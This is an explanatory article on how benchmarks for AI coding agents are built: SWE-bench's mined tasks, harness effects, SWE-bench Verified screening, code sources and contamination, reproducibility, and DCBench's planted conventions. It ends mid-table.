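# Designing benchmarks for AI coding agents: realistic repositories, task selection and contamination

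## What a coding-agent benchmark consists of

A coding-agent benchmark is a set of programming tasks that measures how well an AI system can change existing software. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it submits a result. For each task, the agent receives a copy of a software project and a request, often a bug report, and works without help. Software then grades the changed code, usually by running tests, and the main score is the percentage of tasks solved.

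Earlier tests of programming skill mostly posed self-contained puzzles with answers a few lines long. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took its tasks from the development history of real projects, and later benchmarks have largely kept its format.

The vocabulary comes from how programmers share work. A *repository* holds a project's files and the record of changes to them. A *commit* is one saved state in that record, with an identifier that anyone can use to return to it. Users report bugs and request features in *issues*, which are numbered tickets on the project's page. A *pull request* is a set of changes that a developer offers to a project. The project's maintainers *merge* the changes if they accept them. A *unit test* is a short piece of code that runs one part of a program and compares the result with the expected one.

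### One task, taken apart

A user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, found that the function `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` and filed a short issue with the example and the error message. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this issue as an example of a sound benchmark task.

The agent starts from the SymPy commit just before the developers merged their fix. SWE-bench's data file holds only the project's name and that commit's identifier, which a script uses to restore the code. The average SWE-bench codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests, so much of the work is finding the fault. The request is the issue text, word for word, and averages 195 words across SWE-bench. SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark of longer tasks, adds a written list of requirements and a description of any new functions that the tests call.

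Each task comes with a *container*, a closed-off environment with its own operating-system files, language version and libraries, so that the code can run. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, describes the setup of one task from Django, a framework for building websites. The script copies the repository, resets it to the chosen commit, removes the link to the original on GitHub and installs the project. Old tasks need old software, so a Django task from 2015 runs on Python 3.5. SWE-bench's build scripts mostly did not specify library versions, so two people who build the same container a year apart may get different versions. Epoch AI published ready-made container images to avoid this, but could not build 4 of the 2,294.

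The grader for the SymPy task includes a test the agent never sees, which checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns the expression `2*x/(x-1)`. This is called a *fail-to-pass test* because it fails on the old code and passes on correctly repaired code. *Pass-to-pass tests* check that the repair hasn't broken behaviour that already worked; the median SWE-bench task has 51 of them. The agent solves the task only if every test in both groups passes, so an agent that repairs `kernS` but breaks a neighbouring function scores zero.

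The developers' own fix serves as the *reference solution*, or gold patch. It shows that the task can be solved, because the hidden tests must fail without it and pass with it. The agent's code does not have to resemble it. The median reference solution in SWE-bench changes about 15 lines in a single function, though a few very large changes raise the mean to 33 lines. The entire fix for one Django task, which stops the site from accepting usernames that end in a line break, replaces `$` with `\Z` in two places.

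All of this can be stored in an ordinary folder. Harbor is a framework for running agents on such tasks, and its *Overview* describes a common layout for the folder. The table matches this layout to the fields in SWE-bench's data.

| Part of the task | SWE-bench field | Harbor file or folder | Open to the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository at a fixed commit | `repo`, `base_commit` | `environment/` | Yes |
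| Request | `problem_statement` | `instruction.md` | Yes |
| Container | `version`, `env_install_commit` | `environment/Dockerfile` | Yes |
| Hidden tests | `test_patch`, `FAIL_TO_PASS`, `PASS_TO_PASS` | `tests/` | No |
| Reference solution | `patch` | `solution/` | No |

In Harbor, the test script must write the attempt's score to a file as a number. The score can be 0 or 1, as in SWE-bench, or more fine-grained. Some benchmarks instead grade with a weighted list of criteria (a rubric) or have a second model judge the code. The term "grader" covers test scripts, rubrics and model judges.

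*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid task as one where every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. A builder can check that the reference solution passes and that an empty submission fails, but the definition covers every program anyone might submit. Most of the difficulty in benchmark design comes from this gap between what a builder can check and what the definition requires.

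### The harness

A language model by itself only produces text. The *harness*, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software that connects it to the repository and sets its tools, limits and prompts. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple one. The model gets the issue, a command line and two tools for editing files. It takes one action at a time and reads the output before taking the next. Each turn, the harness shows the model how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) it has left. The limit is 2 million fresh tokens, plus 20 million that the system can reuse from earlier turns. The container has no network access, and Epoch AI deletes all project history later than the issue because it contains the human fix. The prompt also forbids changes to the tests. Renaming a method and updating the tests to match might be reasonable, but the grader would still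 run the original tests.

A benchmark score measures the model and harness together, because the harness controls what the model can read and do. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. Gaps that large may not be typical. Many published comparisons use only one run per harness, and scores also vary between identical runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the larger of their two task sets from SWE-bench Verified, which they ran with four of the models, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed about as many outcomes as repeating a run in the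 same harness.

There were exceptions in both directions. The harness OpenCode lowered one model's score by 8 to 9 points, while another model scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in a rival harness. A harness advantage measured on one model is therefore weak evidence of an advantage on another. The choice of tasks is probably a bigger concern. When Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses, the task accounted for 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. All three models were strong, which lowers the model's share, but the harness's share is small regardless.

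### The SWE-bench recipe

Jimenez and colleagues derived all their tasks from changes that developers had already merged. These are *mined tasks*, as opposed to *authored tasks*, which someone writes for the benchmark and whose solutions are unpublished.

1. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, on the reasoning that heavily used projects tend to have better documentation and better tests.
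2. They kept a pull request only if the maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue, and it touched the project's test files. A script found the link to the issue by looking for phrases such as "fixes #24". This left 11,407 candidates.
3. They split each change in two. Edits to files with a word like "test" in their path became the hidden tests, and the remainder became the reference solution.
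4. They rewound the repository to the commit on which the developer had built the pull request, and took the issue text as the request. Comments under the issue went in only if they predated the developer's first commit, since later discussion could give the fix away.
5. They ran the tests on the old code, added the reference solution and ran them again. A candidate stayed only if the project installed without errors and at least one test turned from fail to pass.

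The last step also removed candidates whose first test run stopped because a function or attribute did not exist. The developer's fix had probably introduced it, under a name that nobody could guess from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django.

Grading an attempt repeats much of the same procedure. The software restores the commit, installs the project, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's changes and reads the results from the test log. If the changes don't apply, even after the software tries to repair the file containing them, the score is zero. A test missing from the log counts as a failure.

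The method is cheap, needs little human labour, and works on any Python project with decent tests. Real users wrote the requests, and project maintainers accepted the solutions. The weakness is that nobody wrote the issues or tests to assess other people's solutions. Developers write tests to check the change they have just made, often after a long discussion that isn't included in the issue text. The solutions are also public, so models trained on public code may have seen them.

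None of this looked urgent in 2023, because models failed nearly every task. They were not yet working as agents. A search program picked out files that seemed relevant, and the model had to write its change from those in a single response. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks, and it solved only 4.8% when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the human fix had edited. In April 2024 the SWE-bench project released SWE-agent, which let a model explore the repository itself. By August the best agents solved 20%.

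### How engineers screened SWE-bench Verified

Once scores reached 20%, it began to matter how many of the remaining 80% of tasks were solvable. OpenAI tested the benchmark for its own use and found tasks that seemed nearly impossible. In one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The report never mentioned a warning, but the hidden test required the repaired function to give a deprecation warning in the exact wording that the developers had settled on while discussing the pull request. An *overly strict test* like this one rejects correct solutions because it requires a detail that the request does not specify.

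OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators hired 93 software developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the full set. Each developer first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then reviewed each task separately. They rated from 0 to 3 how badly the issue under-described the problem and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. They also estimated how long a developer would need for the fix. A 2 or 3 from any reviewer on either question removed the task, as did any other major flaw.

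The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, the screen removed 68.3% of the tasks. From the roughly 540 that remained, OpenAI kept as many as it could of those estimated to take more than an hour, then chose others at random to reach 500. Because one severe rating out of three was enough to remove a task, the screen certainly discarded some good ones, which OpenAI accepted in order to be more confident in the rest.

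GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Part of that increase could be because the remaining tasks were easier. But scores also rose among tasks with the same time estimate, most clearly in the two shortest categories, as one would expect if the screen had removed impossible tasks at every difficulty level.

Screening narrowed SWE-bench Verified, because a task is more likely to pass three strict reviewers if it is small and has one obvious outcome. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) point out that around 90% of the 500 tasks are fixes that take under an hour, 87% are bug fixes and nearly half come from Django. They interpret a high score as evidence of skill at small, well-described repairs in familiar Python code, which seems about right.

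### Why the design is now in dispute

SWE-bench Verified was the standard figure in model announcements for about eighteen months, until OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and signs that models had memorised solutions, and recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. By October, Dan and colleagues had repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, and the best system solved 99.4% of the 642 that remained.

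These reversals matter because people act on the scores. Model developers publish them in release announcements and use them to judge whether a new model is better than the last. Companies that buy or build coding tools use them to choose a model and a harness, as Dan and colleagues note. These companies can also keep a solved benchmark as a regression test, where a sudden failure on an easy task means that something in the product broke. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, charts progress on SWE-Bench Pro on its public dashboard, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents the setup.

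The most demanding use of coding benchmarks is in safety frameworks. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to track dangerous capabilities in its models. In 2024, it used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations to judge whether a model had reached the framework's "Medium" risk level for acting autonomously. OpenAI still describes coding results as an input to deployment decisions.

A safety team and a buyer need protection from opposite errors. Impossible tasks lower scores, and a safety team may then underestimate the model. Lax tests and memorised answers raise scores, and a buyer then pays for skill that the model does not show on the company's own code. No single change to a grader protects both, because loosening a test to accept more correct solutions can also let wrong ones through.

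The builder of a better benchmark makes decisions in a fairly fixed order. The first is which codebase to use, since its source determines how realistic the tasks can be and whether models have already trained on it. The builder then decides which conventions of production software the code should contain, how to word the requests, and which choices each request leaves to the agent. The next steps are to select tasks across a range of difficulty, write the graders, and have people and models look for faults before and after release. For as long as the benchmark is in use, the builder has to keep the tasks out of training data and the answers out of the agent's reach. The number of tasks limits how small a difference between two systems the benchmark can reliably detect.

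## Choosing the codebase: public, private or written for the benchmark

A benchmark builder can copy a public project, buy or license private code, use their own company's code, or write a new project. Anyone can check results on public code, but models have probably been trained on it. Models are less likely to have been trained on private code, but outsiders can rarely inspect it. The table compares the usual case for each source.

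| Source of the code | Realism | Likely exposure in training | Freedom to publish | Main cost | Can outsiders check results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public project | High for open-source work | High for the code; lower for an unpublished solution | Wide, under the project's licence | Writing or screening tasks | Yes |
| Purchased or licensed code | High for the companies sampled | Low | Little, depending on the contract | Fees, plus writing tasks | Rarely |
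| The company's own code | Highest for that company | Low | Almost none | Engineers' time and upkeep | No |
| Code written for the benchmark | Depends on the author; little accumulated mess | None before release | Complete | Writing both the project and the tasks | Yes, if the builder releases it |

### Public projects

Open-source licences let anyone copy, change and republish a project's code, so a benchmark builder can release everything another team needs to repeat an evaluation. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) introduces an Amazon benchmark in which agents work through long series of requests in Python projects. Amazon released the tasks, reference solutions, containers, grader and a record of every evaluated run, so someone who doubts a score can rerun the task or read what the agent did. Each project's code stays under its original licence.

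Model developers can copy the code just as freely. Nearly all the changes in BOBA-Bench predate the models' training cutoffs, and three Claude models reproduced 14–19% of the sampled blocks of changed code almost word for word. They did not measurably complete more of the work in the projects they had memorised, but that comparison is uncertain by 12 to 18 points in either direction, so a sizeable advantage is still possible. Epoch AI rates the contamination risk of SWE-bench Verified as high and warns that its results may not carry over to closed-source code.

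Writing new tasks for public projects deals with part of this problem. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 such tasks in 87 open-source projects and 11 languages. The tasks were written by engineers in the network of Toptal, a company that hires out freelance experts and so gains if AI developers come to value expert-written tasks. Of the 100 starting commits, 82 date from August or September 2026, and the team ran seven models on the tasks in the first ten days of October. Recent commits show the projects as they are today, but they protect less against memorisation than their dates suggest, because most of a mature project's code is far older than its latest commit. Vrdoljak and colleagues accept that the models have probably trained on these repositories.

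The engineers could arrive at a task by four routes:

1. They propose a change to a public project they know well, based on work they have shipped or wished someone would do.
2. They start from an issue that has stayed open for a long time and write their own solution.
3. They *fork* a public project, which means making a separate copy, then add unpublished code and set the task in that code.
4. They use a codebase that they wrote and own.

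On every route, Toptal forbids bugs that someone has already fixed in public and any code from employers or clients. The solution must also stay unpublished.

The last two routes should resist memorisation best, because the agent has to understand code that was never part of a well-known project. Only two of the 100 tasks in the final set use them. One adds about 250 lines of unpublished code to SQLAlchemy, a Python library for working with databases, and requires a check to run before a change to the database's structure. The other uses a payment-processing codebase that belongs to the task's author, though its starting commit is available on GitHub. The remaining 98 tasks use public projects with no added code, so ExpertCrowd-SWE mostly measures how well agents make new changes in code that they have probably seen before.

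Public code is free, but building good tasks on it can take a lot of work. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task in their own projects. For 150 tasks, that comes to more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Toptal's screening also discarded work by design. Of the 39 engineers who contributed, 17 have tasks in the final set of 100.

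### Copyleft and purchased code in SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. It built SWE-Bench Pro from both public and private code, and Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divide the 1,865 tasks into three sets:

| Set | Source | Repositories | Tasks | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Open-source projects with copyleft licences | 11 | 731 | Tasks and scores |
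| Held-out | Other projects of the same kind | 12 | 858 | Nothing; Scale AI keeps the set to test for overfitting |
| Commercial | Private code from startups | 18 | 276 | Scores only |

*Copyleft* licences such as the GPL require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this condition to keep the code out of commercial training data. They also capped each repository at 100 tasks, so that a model could not gain much from knowing one project well, as it could from knowing Django in the original SWE-bench.

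Scale AI got the commercial code from companies it had acquired, from startups its employees had founded, and by buying codebases through partnerships. The commercial set averages 15 tasks per repository, against 66 in the public set, so each codebase has less influence on the score. Deng and colleagues describe the code as enterprise-grade, with complex build systems and layers of dependencies, but it is startup code and probably a poor substitute for the decades-old systems of a bank or an airline.

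Models score lower on the commercial set than on the public one. In September 2025, GPT-5 solved 23.3% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the commercial ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. The gap remained a year later, when Morph, a vendor of coding tools, listed Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at the top of both leaderboards, with 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the commercial set.

Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity of enterprise code. Memorisation of the public projects or a difference in how many tasks are broken would also produce a gap. Comparing the two averages can't distinguish between these explanations, because the sets contain different tasks. OpenAI audited the public tasks for faults, but outsiders can't audit the commercial tasks in the same way because Scale AI cannot release the repositories for legal reasons.

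### Licensed and in-house production code

Some owners allow more access than that. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) describes 60 tasks from Surge AI, another company that sells expert-made data to AI developers. Of these, 38 use 17 private production repositories that Surge AI licensed from three companies. The other 22 use eight open-source projects. Anyone can ask Surge AI for access to the task set, though it isn't available for download.

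One of the private codebases runs a money-management app and has roughly 250,000 lines, fewer than the average SWE-bench codebase. Heiner and colleagues say what sets it apart is years of *technical debt*, the shortcuts and outdated parts that developers never had time to clean up. The mix of languages also differs from SWE-bench's, with Ruby as the main language in 21 tasks and Python in only 13.

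The 17 repositories are less varied than 17 unrelated ones would be, because engineers at one company tend to share habits and libraries. Surge AI's leaderboard also gives a single pass rate per model and no results for individual tasks, so readers can't tell whether agents do worse on the private code than on the open-source projects. That comparison would show what the benchmark gained from licensing private code.

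A company that wants to know which agent to use can avoid the licensing problem by testing on its own code. The data-software company Databricks did this with a codebase of several million lines in more than ten languages. Gaba, Mathur and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase* that public benchmarks had not been representative of that code. They took tasks from pull requests that their engineers had recently merged, keeping those that were written by people, had good tests and touched only a few modules. They then rewrote each description to state the goal without the solution, checked every task by hand, and rewrote any test that required one particular implementation.

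The results gave Databricks a cost comparison that no public leaderboard could have provided. GLM 5.2, an open model, statistically tied with Claude Opus 4.8 on quality and cost $1.28 per task against $1.94. About a quarter of the work that engineers gave their agents was simple, yet they used the most expensive models by default. Databricks found that a mixture of models works best, which also suits its business because it sells software for switching between them. The scores are further limited by the filter for self-contained changes, which removes changes that spread across dozens of modules. Those should be the hardest changes to make in a codebase of this size.

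Meta built a similar benchmark, Harvest, from its *monorepo*, a single enormous repository that holds much of its code (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026, *REAP*). Each task pairs a developer's request to a coding assistant, taken word for word from their conversation, with the change the developer later merged. Most tasks are in Hack, a language that Meta developed and few others use. Refactoring and new features are the largest categories, ahead of the bug fixes that dominate SWE-bench. Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. Meta published its filtering prompts and its instructions for human reviewers, so other companies can copy the method, but the code is proprietary, so outsiders can't verify the scores.

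### Code written for the benchmark

A small repository written for the benchmark, such as Prism Analytics, gives the builder the most control. The builder knows every convention in the code and can place two similar functions side by side to see which one an agent picks. No model has seen the code before release. The builder owns it and can publish all of it, and a small project with few dependencies is easy to run.

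The disorder of production code is hard to reproduce in a codebase written for a benchmark. Production code contains half-finished migrations, duplicate functions that two teams wrote without knowing about each other, and odd behaviour that has to stay because a customer relies on it. An author can imitate these, but tends to include only the irregularities that a task needs, which makes them easier to notice. A small codebase is also less realistic because an agent can read it in full and never has to search for the relevant code. Toptal's reviewers rejected three submissions because the task or the repository was too small.

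Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) argues for preferring code written to meet a real need. On this view, production engineering means understanding an existing design and preserving behaviour that users depend on, and a project without users has no such behaviour. The reasoning is sound, but Specific Labs has a business reason to make the argument, since it licenses private code from companies. Its evidence is also limited. The best system succeeded in 38.8% of attempts, which shows that the tasks are hard, but there are only ten tasks, and Specific Labs did not run comparable ones on synthetic code.

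The choice of codebase depends on what the score is for. A small repository written for the benchmark works well for testing whether an agent follows a particular convention, because the builder can hold everything else constant, but it is a weak predictor of how the agent will perform in a company's main codebase. The SQLAlchemy task in ExpertCrowd-SWE suggests a compromise that more builders could try: a few hundred lines of new code inside a large project with a real history.

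### Making the repository run

Whatever its source, the code has to run before anyone can grade a change to it. Most projects rely on dozens of outside libraries, called *dependencies*, as well as compilers and system packages. For SWE-Bench Pro, professional engineers worked through each project's documentation, wrote build instructions for its container and revised them until the code and its tests ran.

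The next step is to *pin* the dependencies by recording their exact versions, which SWE-bench's build scripts mostly did not do. BOBA-Bench goes further and identifies each container image by its *digest*, a code computed from the image's contents. If a single byte changes, so does the digest, so two teams with the same digest know that they have the same environment.

The containers in ExpertCrowd-SWE have no internet access, so an agent cannot download a missing library. Each container therefore has a *dependency cache*, a local store of the packages the project needs. Each container also has about two processor cores and a fixed memory limit, and the request to the agent includes both figures.

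Production software usually depends on other services. A web application may need a database and a *queue* that holds jobs, such as outgoing emails, until another program handles them. When a check in ExpertCrowd-SWE needs one of these services, the grader starts a fresh copy inside the container on a private port, so data the agent left in its own copy can't affect the result.

Real-SWE includes more of the systems around a company's code. In one task, the agent must repair a billing service that issues every invoice without tax. The container holds the service, a database for the ledger, and both a test and a production version of a tax provider's system. Each business's account determines which version the agent's code should call. Other tasks supply an emulator for Amazon's cloud or connections to tools such as Slack. This setup allows tasks that a bare repository could not support, but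 somebody has to build and maintain each stand-in for an outside service, and it reproduces only the behaviour its builder thought of.

### Deployment as part of the task

Preparing the environment for the agent leaves out work that engineers often do themselves. *ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes some of that work. Its 224 tasks concern *backends*, the server programs that answer requests from websites and apps. In 132 tasks, the environment is ready to use. In the other 92, the agent must also write the container configuration and get the service to start.

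The researchers automated most of the construction. They gave GPT-5 command-line tools and a pool of 2,000 open-source repositories under the permissive MIT licence. For each suitable project, it worked through these steps:

1. It found a group of related addresses to which other programs send requests, and wrote new tests for them.
2. It wrote the container configuration and started the service.
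3. It deleted the code behind one of the addresses and wrote a request to implement the missing function.
4. For the 92 deployment tasks, it also deleted the container configuration.

A task was valid only if the tests passed on the complete project and failed after the deletion. This produced 600 candidates, and the researchers chose 224 of them to balance eight languages and 19 web frameworks.

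The agent works in one container. When it finishes, the grading software builds a second container from the agent's code and configuration, starts the service and sends it real web requests. If the service doesn't start, the agent gets no credit.

Splitting the result into two stages shows where agents fail. On the 92 deployment tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the service running about 78% of the time and passed the functional tests in about 80% of those cases. GPT-5 started fewer than half of the services but passed more than 80% of the functional tests once a service was running. Both models are now old, but the method is still useful, because a single score would have made GPT-5 look like a much weaker programmer. The second percentage can overstate the ability of a model that starts few services, since those may belong to the easier tasks.

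Deployment tasks may also be more sensitive to the harness. GPT-5 scored about 50% across the whole benchmark with the OpenHands harness and below 20% with the simpler mini-SWE-agent, a far wider gap than Liu and Han usually found on SWE-bench Verified. Yang and colleagues used only two models to compare harnesses, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Automation made these tasks easy to create, but the code that GPT-5 deleted is still in the original public repository, so a model may have trained on the exact answer.

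### What breaks reproducibility

An environment that works today can give a different result next month or on another machine, usually because of a *flaky test*, one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) lists common causes: outside services, time-dependent checks, randomly generated data, and *race conditions*, in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first.

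The standard remedy for flaky tests, used in both SWE-Milestone and SWE-Bench Pro, is to run the tests three times and discard any that give inconsistent results. This reliably catches only the worst cases. A test that fails at random one time in ten will give the same result in all three runs 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³). If it stays in the benchmark, it will fail one correct solution in ten. Vrdoljak and colleagues address the causes instead by allowing no grading decision to depend on the network, the clock or random numbers.

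Differences between machines can also change which tasks count. Epoch AI runs only the 484 of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure. A team that ran all 500 and counted the other 16 as failures would report a score up to 3 points lower for the same model. CAIS found faults in Harbor itself during its first large runs of SWE-Bench Pro and contributed fixes. An easy safeguard is to rerun the reference solutions before each evaluation. If one no longer passes, something in the environment has changed.

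Large companies have a harder problem, because restoring an old commit doesn't fully restore the environment in which the developer worked. At Meta, compilers and command-line tools expire after 30 to 365 days, and the indices that the build system relies on expire within days or weeks. The code-search service indexes only the latest version of the repository.

Jha and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from the current code and reversing only the change that solved the task. To confirm that a test fails without the solution, they run it three times and use only the third result, because the first runs often fail while the build system is still setting up. They also discard failures whose logs match known infrastructure errors.

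Reversing an old change gets harder as other developers edit the same lines, so a growing share of tasks becomes unusable. Meta therefore rebuilds the benchmark regularly from recent work, which also keeps the tasks newer than the models' training data. But each edition has different tasks, so to compare a new model with one from last spring, Meta would have to run both on the current edition.

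## Building production conventions into a repository: a worked example

Once the code runs, the builder can decide which conventions it should contain. Development teams agree on many things that no compiler enforces, such as which logging function to call or which button style to use for a deletion. Code that ignores these agreements can work correctly and still fail review. DCBench is a small benchmark of such cases, and its published rules, traps and scores show how a builder adds a convention to a repository and how that can go wrong.

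*Context-Augmented Code Generation* (Dillon and Varanasi, 2026) uses DCBench to compare two setups. In the baseline, Anthropic's Claude Code works from the codebase alone. In the other, it also has Brief, a product that stores a company's decisions and passes the relevant ones to the coding agent. Dillon and Varanasi work for the company that sells Brief, so they had a commercial interest in finding a large gap.

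### The application and its house rules

The repository contains Prism Analytics, a fictional analytics website with a dashboard, user settings and an admin area. It uses the Next.js web framework and a SQLite database. Ecosyste.ms (2026), an index of open-source projects, lists the repository at 171 KB, so an agent could probably read all of it. Dillon and Varanasi also invented a company to go with the code, including 15 recorded decisions, three typical users, five pieces of customer feedback and three competitors.

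The most serious rules concern authentication. An *API route* is an address where a browser or other program can request data or an action. In Prism Analytics, every API route must run inside the function `withAuth`, which confirms who is making the request, and must check the incoming data with Zod, a validation library. One forgotten check can expose customers' data, and a reviewer can spot a missing standard wrapper faster than a flaw in handwritten code. The shared authentication code is in a *middleware* file, which runs before the routes. A comment there prohibits changes because of SOC 2, a standard under which outside auditors examine how a company protects customer data. Changing code they have already examined could require another review.

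Long lists need *pagination*, sending results one page at a time. The simplest method is to have the database skip the first 200 rows, for example, and return the next 50. This gets slower on later pages, and if someone deletes a row between two requests, the reader misses an item. With *cursor pagination*, the server returns a marker for the last item it sent, and the next request continues from there. Prism Analytics has helper functions for this method, and the team requires it for every list. The recorded reason is that five partner companies complained about having to handle both methods. A partner's program can also break when the format changes.

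Shared design components keep the interface consistent and let a team fix a fault in one place. New code must use `DateRangePicker` for choosing dates. The older `CalendarRange` is *deprecated*, which means it still works but new code should avoid it. Pages show a `ShimmerSkeleton` placeholder while data loads. Buttons that only read data have the `secondary` style and buttons that change data have the `primary` style, so users can tell which clicks have consequences.

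The audit-logging rule requires a function called `withAuditLog`, which wraps an operation and records it, along with the number of rows involved, in the format of the company's compliance report. An administrator needs these records for a quarterly SOC 2 review. If an export goes unrecorded, the company can't show who took which data.

### Planting the decisions

The builder plants a decision by adding a rule to the scenario and writing at least one task in which the agent has to follow or break it. Each place where the agent faces this choice is a *decision point*. Dillon and Varanasi use several kinds of trap.

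For audit logging, the trap is a second function, `createAuditEntry`, which also writes to the audit log but leaves out the row count and doesn't match the compliance report. Brief's *46% to 95%*, the company's summary of the benchmark, explains that only the stored product decision records this difference. The date-picker trap is leftover code in the notification settings, which still import the deprecated `CalendarRange` component. An agent that copies from that page will copy the component too.

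The middleware trap is milder, because the rule is in a comment in the file. The agent has to add rate limiting, which restricts how many requests one user can make, without editing the frozen file. The feature-flag rule is that new features must have a switch in PostHog, a service that lets a team turn a feature on for some users and quickly off again, but an agent can't learn this from the repository.

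Dillon and Varanasi sort the decisions by how much the code reveals about them. An agent can discover a *visible* decision by reading the code. For a *partly visible* decision, the approved function exists but nothing marks it as compulsory. An *invisible* decision has no trace in the repository. Each decision also has a weight: 1 for a style convention, 2 for an important pattern, and 3 for a compliance or security rule that should block a merge. The tasks test 12 of the 15 decisions.

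| Rule | Weight | Trace in the code | Passed by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-001: use `DateRangePicker` | 2 | Visible | 1 of 1 |
| D-003: match the button style to the action | 1 | Visible | 2 of 2 |
| D-004: use cursor pagination | 2 | Visible | 1 of 2 |
| D-005: show `ShimmerSkeleton` while loading | 2 | Visible | 1 of 1 |
| D-006: leave the authentication middleware alone | 3 | Visible | 2 of 2 |
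| D-009: put tests beside the code they test | 1 | Visible | 0 of 1 |
| D-011: send notifications only as digests | 2 | Visible | 1 of 1 |
| D-013: query the database through Drizzle, a library | 2 | Visible | 0 of 1 |
| D-002: use `withAuditLog` | 3 | Partly visible | 1 of 3 |
| D-010: use `withAuth` and Zod on API routes | 3 | Partly visible | 1 of 3 |
| D-008: put new features behind PostHog flags | 2 | Invisible | 0 of 1 |
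| D-014: define settings with a particular library | 3 | Invisible | 0 of 1 |

The results in the table add up to 19 checks, but the task list has only 18, because the table counts two passes for the middleware rule and only the rate-limiting task tests it. The 18 checks are worth 41 points. Dillon and Varanasi call these points "decision points", but they are units of score.

The weights have little effect on the overall result. The baseline earned 46% of the points, and it would have scored 50% (9 of 18) if every check counted equally. The weights matter more within a single task. An export with no audit record still earns half the points for the right date picker and button, although a team that took the audit rule seriously would refuse to merge it. The choice of library for settings counts as much as the security and audit rules.

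### Checking a convention by searching for its name

DCBench's grader uses *regular expressions*, which are search patterns for text. For each rule, it searches the agent's changes for a sign of compliance, such as `withAuditLog` in an added line, and a sign of the trap, such as an import of `CalendarRange`. This method is fast and costs little to run, and it always gives the same change the same score.

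A name is only loosely connected to what the code does, so a plain search for `withAuditLog` would accept a comment promising to add it later, or a call that wraps the wrong operation. It would also reject code that wrote an identical record through a new function with a different name. The builder also has to decide what happens when a change matches both patterns or neither. In the search-feature task, Dillon and Varanasi mark the baseline's use of Drizzle as "unclear", noting possible handwritten database queries, and give it no points.

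The checks also applied some rules where they arguably didn't belong. One task is to add a dark-mode switch that remembers the user's choice. The baseline stored the choice in the browser, which requires no new application settings, but lost three points for not defining settings with the approved library. Another is to add a way to delete many items at once and to log the action. The baseline logged it with `createAuditEntry` and lost three points under the `withAuditLog` rule, although Dillon and Varanasi summarise that rule as covering data exports.

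In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) build text checks more carefully. They had Claude Opus 5 extract contribution rules from the documentation of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and turn 823 of them into small checking programs. The first part of each program finds anything in the agent's work that the rule covers, and the second part judges it. If the first part finds nothing, the rule is marked *not applicable* and doesn't affect the compliance rate. With that option, the baseline would probably not have lost three points on the dark-mode task.

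The programs also come with example cases, usually at least one that satisfies the rule, one that violates it and one to which it doesn't apply. Django's convention is to write commit summaries in the past tense and end them with a full stop. The full stop is easy to check. For the tense, the program accepts verbs ending in "-ed" and a list of 118 irregular forms. Dang and colleagues label this an *approximate* check and record how it can go wrong. On the Django commits that agents made in their experiment, its results matched a human reader's 99.6% of the time.

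Other approximate checks have deeper problems. For example, Astropy's documentation uses a lower-case name for the software package and a capitalized one for the project behind it. A text search can confirm that each mention uses one of the two spellings, but not whether the writer meant the package or the project. Of the 823 checks, 529 are approximate. Two engineers reviewed a sample of 150, and their verdicts imply that about 87% of all the checks encode their rule correctly. They disagreed most often about checks that applied a rule too widely.

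### Scoring the CSV export

One DCBench task is to add a button to the analytics dashboard for exporting data as a CSV file, a plain-text table that any spreadsheet program can open. Users must be able to choose a date range and see how many records they will export. The request doesn't mention audit logs or specify which components to use.

| Rule | Points available | What the check looks for | Baseline | With Brief |
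|---|---|---|---|---|
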